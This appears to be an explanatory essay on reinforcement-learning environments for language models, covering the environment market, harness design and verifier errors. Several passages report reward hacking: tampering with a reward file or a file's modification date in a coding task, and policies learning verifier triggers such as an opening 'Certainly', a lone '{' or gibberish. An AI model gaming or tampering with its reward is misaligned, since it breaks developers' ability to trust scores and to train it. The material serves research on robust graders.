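Most of this trade is private, and Barber and Denain's study is the most detailed public account of it. They interviewed 18 people at environment startups, leading labs and "neolabs" (newer model developers such as Cursor), nine by call and nine by text message or email. Four more people checked the findings but did not contribute any.

The prices below come from these interviews, except the price of a simple website copy, which Barber and Denain take from SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel's research firm.

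| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Founders and a neolab researcher |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

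If the cost of each were spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add $1,000 per task and the simple website about $67. The price of a task is also modest compared with the cost of training on it. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task, so a bad task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price in computing.

Interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". For example, a model may hack a task by finding the solution online or in later versions of the code that the developer forgot to remove from the repository. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Reward hacking remained the top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

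Difficulty came next, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because the model may learn to solve the hardest ones later in training. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches around 70 percent and move on to harder ones.

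Demand was moving from mathematics towards office work. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but one founder said mathematical skills don't transfer as well to other areas. Coding remained a major source of demand. Interviewees expected growth in tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and in longer tasks that involve several applications. The main difficulty for sellers was making more tasks without lowering their quality. Experts were not especially hard to find, but managers had to motivate them, check their work and make sure they weren't using language models to write the tasks.

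Eighteen people is a small sample, and some of them sell environments, so they have reason to say that good ones are scarce and expensive. The estimate of the price per task is better supported than most of the figures, because a researcher at a neolab gave the same range as the founders. The figure for the exclusive-rights premium comes from two sellers. Barber and Denain expected the picture to change considerably within a year.

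### Sellers and buyers

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. The sum is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen, often as a new company's first customer, and that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, even 500 copies would cost only $10 million, so a billion-dollar budget would have to go mostly to other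 things, such as tasks and copies of more complex software.

Larger companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, now sell environments too. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for agents. Mercor's experts already wrote tasks and scoring rubrics, and Deeptune built the applications the tasks run in (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). It will spend part of the money on more environments and plans to sell to ordinary companies as well as AI labs. Mercor first builds a benchmark from a customer's own work, then trains a model to do better on it.

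Mercor's revenue is a poor guide to the size of the environment market because the figures cited here don't separate environments from the company's other work. Its co-founder, Foody, said that annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June 2026. Revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to a report in The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

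Investors have also backed smaller sellers. In July 2026, Dina reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million to build environments for training and testing agents. Prime Intellect raised $130 million the same month. The company reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, including its sales of computing (Silicon Valley Daily, *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect*, 2026).

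Labs also build their own environments, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Secrecy became a stronger reason in March 2026, when hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus reports that the stolen data included records of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines.

### Open collections and shared interfaces

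Most sellers keep their environments private, but there are large open collections. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub distributes environments as versioned Python packages. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes how the company used environments from the Hub to train and evaluate its own model. *Scaling Agentic RL* gives tasks in software engineering, terminal use and web research a common interface. Before that, each collection had its own harness, container conventions and grading scripts, so a developer who wanted to combine collections had to get each one working separately.

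Openly available environments with many tools are still scarce. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) addresses this with an environment that expands its own set of tasks. One agent writes new tasks in a game with a second agent, and the tasks are meant to become more varied and difficult over time.

OpenEnv, another open-source project, is closer to Gym. A training program calls `reset()` and `step()` and gets back much the same information as in Gym, but the environment runs on a server, which can be a separate machine from the one training the model. OpenEnv's maintainers explain this design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). They announced in October 2026 that the project was joining the foundation. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym is a library for the same purpose.

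The model doesn't need to see the `step` function. In one example from Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a model learns to play the word game Wordle by calling a tool named `guess`, and a short piece of code passes each guess to `step`. Hugging Face recommends descriptive tool names because the model has to learn what each tool does. It also reports that in Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave a clearer signal than partial credit.

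A common interface makes environments easier to exchange, but each environment's author still decides what counts as success. A training program can use the same calls to run a good environment or a bad one.

### The case for the packaged sense

The best argument for this usage is that it names what is scarce. Developers could take the text for a model's first stage of training from the internet, but Kourabi and Patel point out that most tasks for reinforcement learning have to be built from scratch. Even in programming, where public material is plentiful, little of it is usable as it stands. They describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. An automated process selected those that fixed a well-described problem and came with suitable tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only those where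 some tests failed at first and all of those passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent of the original pull requests.

In the classical sense, the environment is everything outside the agent. An environment packaged with its tasks, tools and graders is a product with an author and a price. It can also have a version number, which makes results comparable, and Gym gave CartPole a version number for this reason. Harbor's developers compare tasks to software packages that people should maintain and improve over time.

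A buyer can also inspect a package before training on it by running the reference solution, asking an expert to solve the task without help, and reading the rollouts that received high rewards. These checks find faults that a training curve would not show. OpenEnv's maintainers describe a project in which a model learned to paint watercolours by writing code. If the rendering program timed out or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt received a reward of 0, as if the painting had been bad. GRPO would have made the code in these attempts less probable, so the developer excluded them from the group.

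### What a packaged environment takes for granted

A lab that buys an environment usually wants a model that can do a certain kind of job, so the grader has to measure how well the model does that job. This is easier when the job is to find the cheapest listing than when it is to write a memo. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which describes a model for office work, argues that most professional work cannot be checked by unit tests or by programs that search for an expected answer. The company instead shapes a reward for each task. The problem is milder in programming, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some reflect better engineering decisions. A grader can also reward only part of what its author wanted. For example, checks on a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle rewarded the bicycle before the model had learned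 to draw the bird.

A clone also has to behave like the software it copies. Barber and Denain quote a lab researcher as saying "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that developers let a language model write the copy without much checking. A model trained on such a site may learn to work around errors that the real one doesn't have. The companies that make the original software understand its unusual cases best. Some of them work with labs, while others try to block agents. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has limited automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy.

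Finally, the buyer assumes that skill gained on the package's tasks will carry over to others, though even a small change in a task can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds. In Calendar Gym, an environment built by Turing, agents schedule meetings without full access to other people's calendars. They succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the task gave the exact identifier of each calendar, but only about 40 percent of the time when it described the calendars in ordinary language. If the environment always supplied identifiers, its buyer would overestimate how well the agent will handle requests from real colleagues.

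Some evidence suggests that skills do carry over within a field. Paper Instruments trained an open model on artificial tasks in areas such as finance and law, and the model's scores rose on all six office-work benchmarks the company tried, by 4.1 points on average. These benchmarks cover the same broad kind of work as the training, so the result is little evidence of transfer to other fields. Mercor's co-founder Adarsh Hiremath argues that a model with a high score on a public benchmark can still fail on the systems and rules of a particular business. Mercor has an interest in making this argument because it sells custom benchmarks, but the Calendar Gym result suggests the concern is reasonable.

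## Whether the reward and the harness belong to the agent or to the environment

A packaged environment usually includes a grader and sometimes a harness, which is the software that calls the model in a loop, runs its tool calls and manages the text it reads. Researchers disagree about whether the reward belongs to the agent or to the environment, and developers have a similar disagreement about the harness. Where they draw the boundary changes what a value function refers to and can obscure what a model can alter and what it has learned to depend on, although it doesn't change how a running program behaves.

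### The reward as the agent's own reading of the world

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to rewrite it. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, argues instead that the world only changes state and that the agent turns what it sees into a reward.

The soda-can robot shows why it is appealing to treat the reward as part of the agent. The office contains cans, chairs and a charging point, but nothing in it produces a reward of 1 when the robot picks up a can. Someone programmed the robot to count cans. Another robot in the same office could be programmed to earn its reward for clean floors, without any change to the office.

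Sutton and Barto could accept all of this, because Goldberg's agent corresponds to the whole robot and theirs only to the part that learns and chooses. Suppose a programmer moves CartPole's alternative reward rule, which gives −1 when the pole falls, from `env.step` into the agent's code. The rule can still read the pole's angle and the cart's position, so it returns the same numbers and the learning algorithm makes the same updates.

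This works only if the agent observes enough to compute the reward. In the Go task, the test script examines a compiled program that the model may never have run, so the model cannot always work out its reward from the text it has read.

Goldberg's account does fit how developers reuse software. Tasks with different graders can share one Excel clone, so the clone doesn't determine the reward. Barber and Denain note that in traditional terms the environment includes the reward function, and a task is a starting state. In the industry's terms, the grader is part of the task. The reward is then outside the agent, as in the textbook definition, but also outside the part of the package that changes state.

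### Internal rewards for limited agents

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Most research assumes that the two are the same. Sorg and colleagues instead treat the internal reward as one more setting of the agent, and choose the internal reward that leads the agent to earn the most objective reward.

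They tested this on a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm appears at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead, and from some squares it needs to look eight moves ahead to find the worm. With a shorter plan, every route can look equally worthless, and the bird then moves at random. The internal reward therefore had two parts:

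internal reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second part, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9β₂. The bird therefore explores systematically.

The bird moved randomly under either reward when it did no planning, and the worm reward alone was optimal when the bird planned eight or more moves ahead. Between those depths, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning.

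In another experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but could not see a worm until it was on the same square.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Worm reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The best internal reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. An agent that used the designer's goal as its internal reward did far worse than one that moved at random.

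These are tiny simulated worlds, and finding a good internal reward took many simulations with a known objective reward. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. But the distinction applies to language models too. The KL penalty in RLHF is part of the number that training increases, yet developers don't value low KL divergence in the finished model for its own sake. Like the bird's novelty term, the penalty compensates for a limitation of the training process, in this case the reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar text.

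The experiments support having two rewards, which differs from Goldberg's conclusion. The designer's reward is still outside the agent and determines which internal reward is best.

### Conflicting definitions of the harness

Prime Intellect used to define the harness as part of the environment but now defines it as part of the agent. In July 2026, its *verifiers v1* split the environment into a taskset (the data, tools and scoring), a harness and a runtime (where the harness runs), so that developers could run any set of tasks under any compatible harness. Its later documentation, *Environment Hub*, defines an agent as a harness, a model and a runtime policy. "Environment" now means the control flow between agents, which covers how many work on a task, in what order, and how the results are judged.

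NVIDIA's *Environments*, which documents NeMo Gym, includes the harness in both the environment and the agent. It lists an environment's parts as a dataset, an agent harness, a verifier and a state, and describes the model as external. It also gives the formula "Agent = model + agent harness". Both statements make sense if "environment" means everything a developer supplies apart from the model, and "agent" means whatever acts once the program is running. But the agent and the environment then overlap, which the classical definition doesn't allow.

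Other definitions divide the software differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the program that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. It calls the system prompt, tool descriptions and context management "scaffolding". It also reports a broader usage, in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" as another name for an agent harness, which it distinguishes from an evaluation harness, the software that runs the tasks and grades the results. "Harness" on its own may therefore include the grader.

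In Harbor's *Core Concepts*, an agent is a program that completes tasks. In Hugging Face's guide to Harbor, "harness/agent" is a single term for the tools and the loop. Hugging Face's glossary uses "policy" for the behaviour of the whole system, which depends on the prompts and tools as well as the model's weights, but in papers on training it usually means the model alone.

### One coding agent with three boundaries

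These choices change what the terms of a decision process refer to, as the Go task from Harbor illustrates. Suppose the model writes 600 tokens, which make up four shell commands and a final message, and the tests then run in a separate container. A researcher could draw the agent's boundary around the token sampler (the network and the rule that picks each token), around the model and its harness, or around the whole sandbox.

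| | Token sampler | Model and harness | Whole sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agent | Harness, container, tests | Container, tests | Tests and the supply of tasks |
| State | The text so far, the harness's memory and the container; the sampler reads only the text | The container's files and processes; the agent sees the output of its commands | The task as delivered |
| Action | One token | One command, or the final message | The finished program |
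| Reward | 0 until the last token, then the test result | 0 until the final message, then the test result | The test result |
| Steps | 600 | 5 | 1 |

The last column has the same form as InstructGPT's bandit environment, with a compiled program in place of a written response.

Without discounting, a successful attempt has a return of 1 in every column. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents inside existing harnesses, typically uses this setting. With a discount rate of 0.99 per step, the return from the start of the same attempt is about 0.002 if the agent is the token sampler, 0.96 if it is the model and harness, and 1 if it is the whole sandbox. A developer who discounts rewards therefore has to decide what counts as a step. Even "turn" is ambiguous because harnesses define it differently, which is partly why *OpenForgeRL* limits rollouts by time rather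 than by number of turns.

Training software often has to work at the token sampler's boundary. Prime Intellect places a server between the harness and the model. The server passes on each request and records the tokens and their probabilities. Yu and colleagues use a similar proxy. The learning algorithm then updates the model on the tokens the model generated and leaves the harness unchanged.

The harness also complicates the token-level decision process, in which each new state is the old text plus one token. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses prompt the model to summarize it and then restart from the summary. The next state is then a new, shorter text. Prime Intellect trains on each stretch between summaries as a separate sample.

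### Value functions that depend on the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary can change a theoretical result about an algorithm without changing the algorithm. Jiang's example is Atari games, where programmers commonly shrink each screen image before the neural network reads it. The program runs identically whether they count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. But the optimal value function generally differs, because it takes the small image as input if the shrinking belongs to the environment and the full image if it belongs to the agent.

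His smallest example is a one-step problem with two equally likely situations, A and B. The only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't distinguish A from B, so the only estimate available to it is 0.5 for both.

If the boundary puts this confusion inside the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the confusion belongs to the environment, there is just one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard kind of guarantee says that the learned policy earns at least

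v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)),

where v* is the best possible average reward, here 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions and is 1 here. ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0, and ε_approx is the error of the best available estimate. With the confusion in the environment, the guarantee is 0.5. With the confusion in the agent, it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless, since no reward is below 0. The policy earns 0.5 either way because it has only one action to choose.

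Jiang replaces the usual assumptions with ones that refer only to the learner's estimates on data it could collect. In the example, these assumptions give a guarantee of 0.5 wherever the boundary is.

A harness that shortens long tool output creates the same situation. Suppose the model runs some tests and stops, and the harness has cut the log line showing whether they passed. If half of such attempts succeed, the best estimate a value model can make from the shortened log alone is 0.5. That estimate is perfect if the harness counts as part of the environment, but if the harness counts as part of the agent, the true value is 1 or 0 and the same estimate is always off by 0.5.

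### Agents that can reach their reward

The boundary has more practical importance when an agent can change how its reward is produced. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task that people want done, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward comes from a reward process, which typically includes a program that computes the reward and a way to collect the program's input. It may also include a way for people to update the program.

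A standard decision process has one fixed reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the reward function parameters Θₜ that can change over time, partly through the agent's actions:

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*).

In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. If the agent managed to reverse the sign for rocks, it could increase its observed reward by pushing rocks into the goal area, while its intended reward fell.

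Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In the Go task, a model that overwrote `reward.txt` with a 1 would be tampering with the reward function, since they count changes to its output as well as its code. If the test script checked when `main.go` was last modified, a model that edited the file and reset the date would be tampering with the input, because the script would be intact but its information would be false. If no test checked `main.go`, a model that edited it would only be gaming the reward function, which they do not count as tampering.

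They analyse these cases with diagrams of cause and effect. If no chain of causes leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to its reward, the agent has nothing to gain by changing that function. If there is such a chain, the agent may still have nothing to gain, so the diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

Everitt and colleagues note that researchers often count the reward process as part of the agent. Reward tampering is then an example of embedded agency, a set of problems that arise when an agent is part of the environment it acts on. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, a reward that the agent can rewrite at will is not external to the agent, even if the code that returns the reward is in an object called `env`. Whether a reward is external therefore depends more on file permissions and network access than on definitions.

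In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. A coding agent with a shell may now need only one command to tamper with its reward. Harbor keeps the reward file inside the container, where a process the model left running could change it if it had the right permissions. NVIDIA supports running the tests either in the model's sandbox or in a fresh one. A fresh sandbox keeps leftover processes from interfering, but the tests still have to examine files the model produced.

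### Training across several harnesses

A model trained in a single harness can perform worse in others, so the question of where the harness belongs is not only about labels. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, lists three problems that follow from such training. The model makes more formatting errors when the format for tool calls changes, it gets worse when the harness arranges the conversation history differently, and it may rely on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop.

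Yu and colleagues measured part of this on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as reading email. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the same tasks in either one harness or three, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
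|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

In the first row, the same model weights are tested on the same tasks, and the score varies almost threefold depending on the harness. This supports Anthropic's view that a test of an agent is a test of the model and harness together. Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 and 4.6 in the other two harnesses. The last row shows that a model can learn several harnesses at once, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in a new one.

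Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested that directly. They divided the harness into a system prompt, a tool interface, the form of observations, context management and a workflow, and wrote three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained a model on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different components appeared together exactly twice. They then tested the model on 18 others and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which they had not used in training.

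Training a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on many harnesses instead of one raised the average score on the new combinations by 9.8 points. With PPO, the gain was 3.6 points. On a benchmark of professional tasks run in Claude Code, the original model scored 6.8 percent. GRPO in a single harness lowered this to 5.8 percent, and GRPO in 18 harnesses raised it to 14.8 percent. Bai and colleagues kept the tasks and the underlying environment the same, so only the harness varied during training.

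Using more harnesses does not always help. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean only the system prompt. They trained a search agent that could send several queries at once, and rewarded only correct answers and formatting. After training with one prompt, the agent searched in parallel on 91 percent of turns under that prompt. It averaged 45 percent under other prompts that asked for parallel search or set out a format for it, and 2 percent under prompts that didn't mention it.

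When Zhang and colleagues mixed all 33 of their prompts from the start, the agent searched in parallel less often than before training. They attribute this to GRPO, because each prompt gets too few attempts when there are many prompts. With only a few prompts, the agent soon searches in parallel on every attempt, so GRPO has no differences left to compare. They solved this by training on three prompts at a time and replacing each one once the agent had learned to search in parallel under it.

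On 12 new prompts, this agent searched in parallel on 89 percent of turns, compared with 2 percent for an agent trained on three fixed prompts. Their accuracy differed much less, at 51.3 and 49.6 percent. The accuracy gain was larger on shopping questions with a different search tool, where this agent scored 43.7 percent and the best agents trained on fixed prompts scored 38.1 percent. A behaviour can therefore depend heavily on the harness even when accuracy barely changes.

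Developers of larger models have adopted the same idea. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training on many "mini-harnesses", all built from one minimal loop. Its developers preferred these to commercial harnesses, which add their own safeguards and instructions to the loop. But varying the harness hasn't removed the model's dependence on it. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its method beat the alternatives in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, yet the model scored lower in each than in the harness it was trained to use.

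Developers can also use the scores to improve the harness. Zhang and colleagues froze their models' weights and searched for a better system prompt. The search result was 12.6 points higher with a model trained on rotating prompts than with the untrained model. This kind of search changes the prompt in response to the score and keeps the model fixed as part of the environment, which reverses their roles in training.

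## Whether verified rewards are ground truth and learned rewards only proxies

Whether a reward measures what the designers want is a separate question from which side of the agent's boundary it belongs on. Many researchers treat verified rewards, which come from a program that checks answers, as the ground truth, and learned rewards, which come from a reward model, as only a proxy for it. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the rewards from deterministic checkers "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Pan and colleagues are less consistent, labeling RLVR "ground-truth verification" but also calling reward designs in general "the proxy for ground truth answers".

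The contrast between verified and learned rewards is easiest to test on tasks with a single right answer, because researchers can check whether each response was rewarded correctly. The contrast partly holds on these tasks. Rules that match answers rarely accept a wrong answer, although they reject many right ones. But training can fail with either kind of reward if the policy learns to trigger the same grading error repeatedly.

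### Over-optimization of learned rewards

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for preference reward models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

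They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, the results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

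Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both can depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. At d = 4, the gold score would be back at 0. The proxy's score keeps rising far beyond the gold score's peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the loss. A larger policy started with a higher gold score but did not over-optimize more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

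Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any rise in the proxy score then comes from selecting responses whose scores were raised by noise. The other half is a real improvement, so this kind of noise reduces the gain but never reverses it.

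The "ground truth" in this experiment was itself a learned reward model, so the curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human judges rated outputs worse after too much optimization against a reward model, but they took far fewer measurements.

More recent work has examined how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K allow an average gain in true reward of no more than

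σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. A developer who lets the policy move further than the data supports therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimization. Extra data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

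To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fit about as well for the smallest proxy. The trend persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, and they didn't use human preferences. They also cite evidence that the rise and fall occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

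### Errors that verifiers make

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on maths answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 percent of the answers the verifiers accepted were right. But the verifiers also rejected 14 percent of right answers on average, and 22 percent on a harder dataset. A rule may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, for example. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the response or the reference answer as the main cause of such errors. Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers rejected right answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. They used GPT-4o to judge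 which answers were right, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Three of the verifiers they cover show how much the rates differ:

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
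| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, on other test data | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. A verifier's settings also affect how often it errs. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found that one verifier accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

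Adding a learned verifier to a rule can recover some of the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the answers the rule had rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0 to 57.3 percent on six maths benchmarks and lengthened training by about a quarter. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong learned verifier matters most when the answers in the training data are hard to check.

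### How many rewarded attempts are right

The share of rewarded attempts that are correct depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, and the policy makes 1,000 attempts.

| Right attempts | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are right |
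|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

On hard problems, wrong attempts are so common that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the right ones. A verifier whose accepted answers are 99 percent right on easier problems may therefore be much less reliable on harder ones. If a verifier rejects 14 percent of right answers, and 99 percent of the answers it accepts are right when the policy succeeds 70 percent of the time, it must accept about 2 percent of wrong answers. If those rates stay the same on problems that the policy solves one time in fifty, fewer than half of the rewarded attempts will be right.

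Even so, training can still move in the right direction if the errors are random. In the table's last row, the average reward is 0.065. A right attempt earns 0.80 on average, which is 0.735 above the mean, and a wrong attempt earns 0.05, which is 0.015 below it. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are wrong, yet over many updates the policy becomes less likely to answer wrongly. The difference between right and wrong attempts is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general it is

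J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

As Gupta and Joshi explain, theory predicts that random errors slow learning in proportion to J, that learning stops when J is 0, and that it goes backwards when J is negative. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor.)

Experiments partly support the theory. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Other researchers found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. In experiments with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

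### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Now suppose the false positives in the last row follow a pattern, because the verifier accepts every response that opens with a certain phrase. Such a response always gets a reward of 1, which is 0.935 above the mean, while a right answer averages only 0.735 above it. Training then favors the phrase over the right answer. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate rises far above 5 percent.

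Egashira and colleagues built errors like this into simple arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a correct verifier. When the verifier instead accepted responses that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so brought too little reward.

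Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recheck answers a rule had rejected. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers it recovered from 49 to 62 percent and made its acceptances more reliable. But during reinforcement learning with this verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

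Before fine-tuning, the same model did not cause this failure in training, although it accepted empty symbols as correct 23.6 percent of the time in a direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Another verifier, xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, produced rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable its rewards will be in training.

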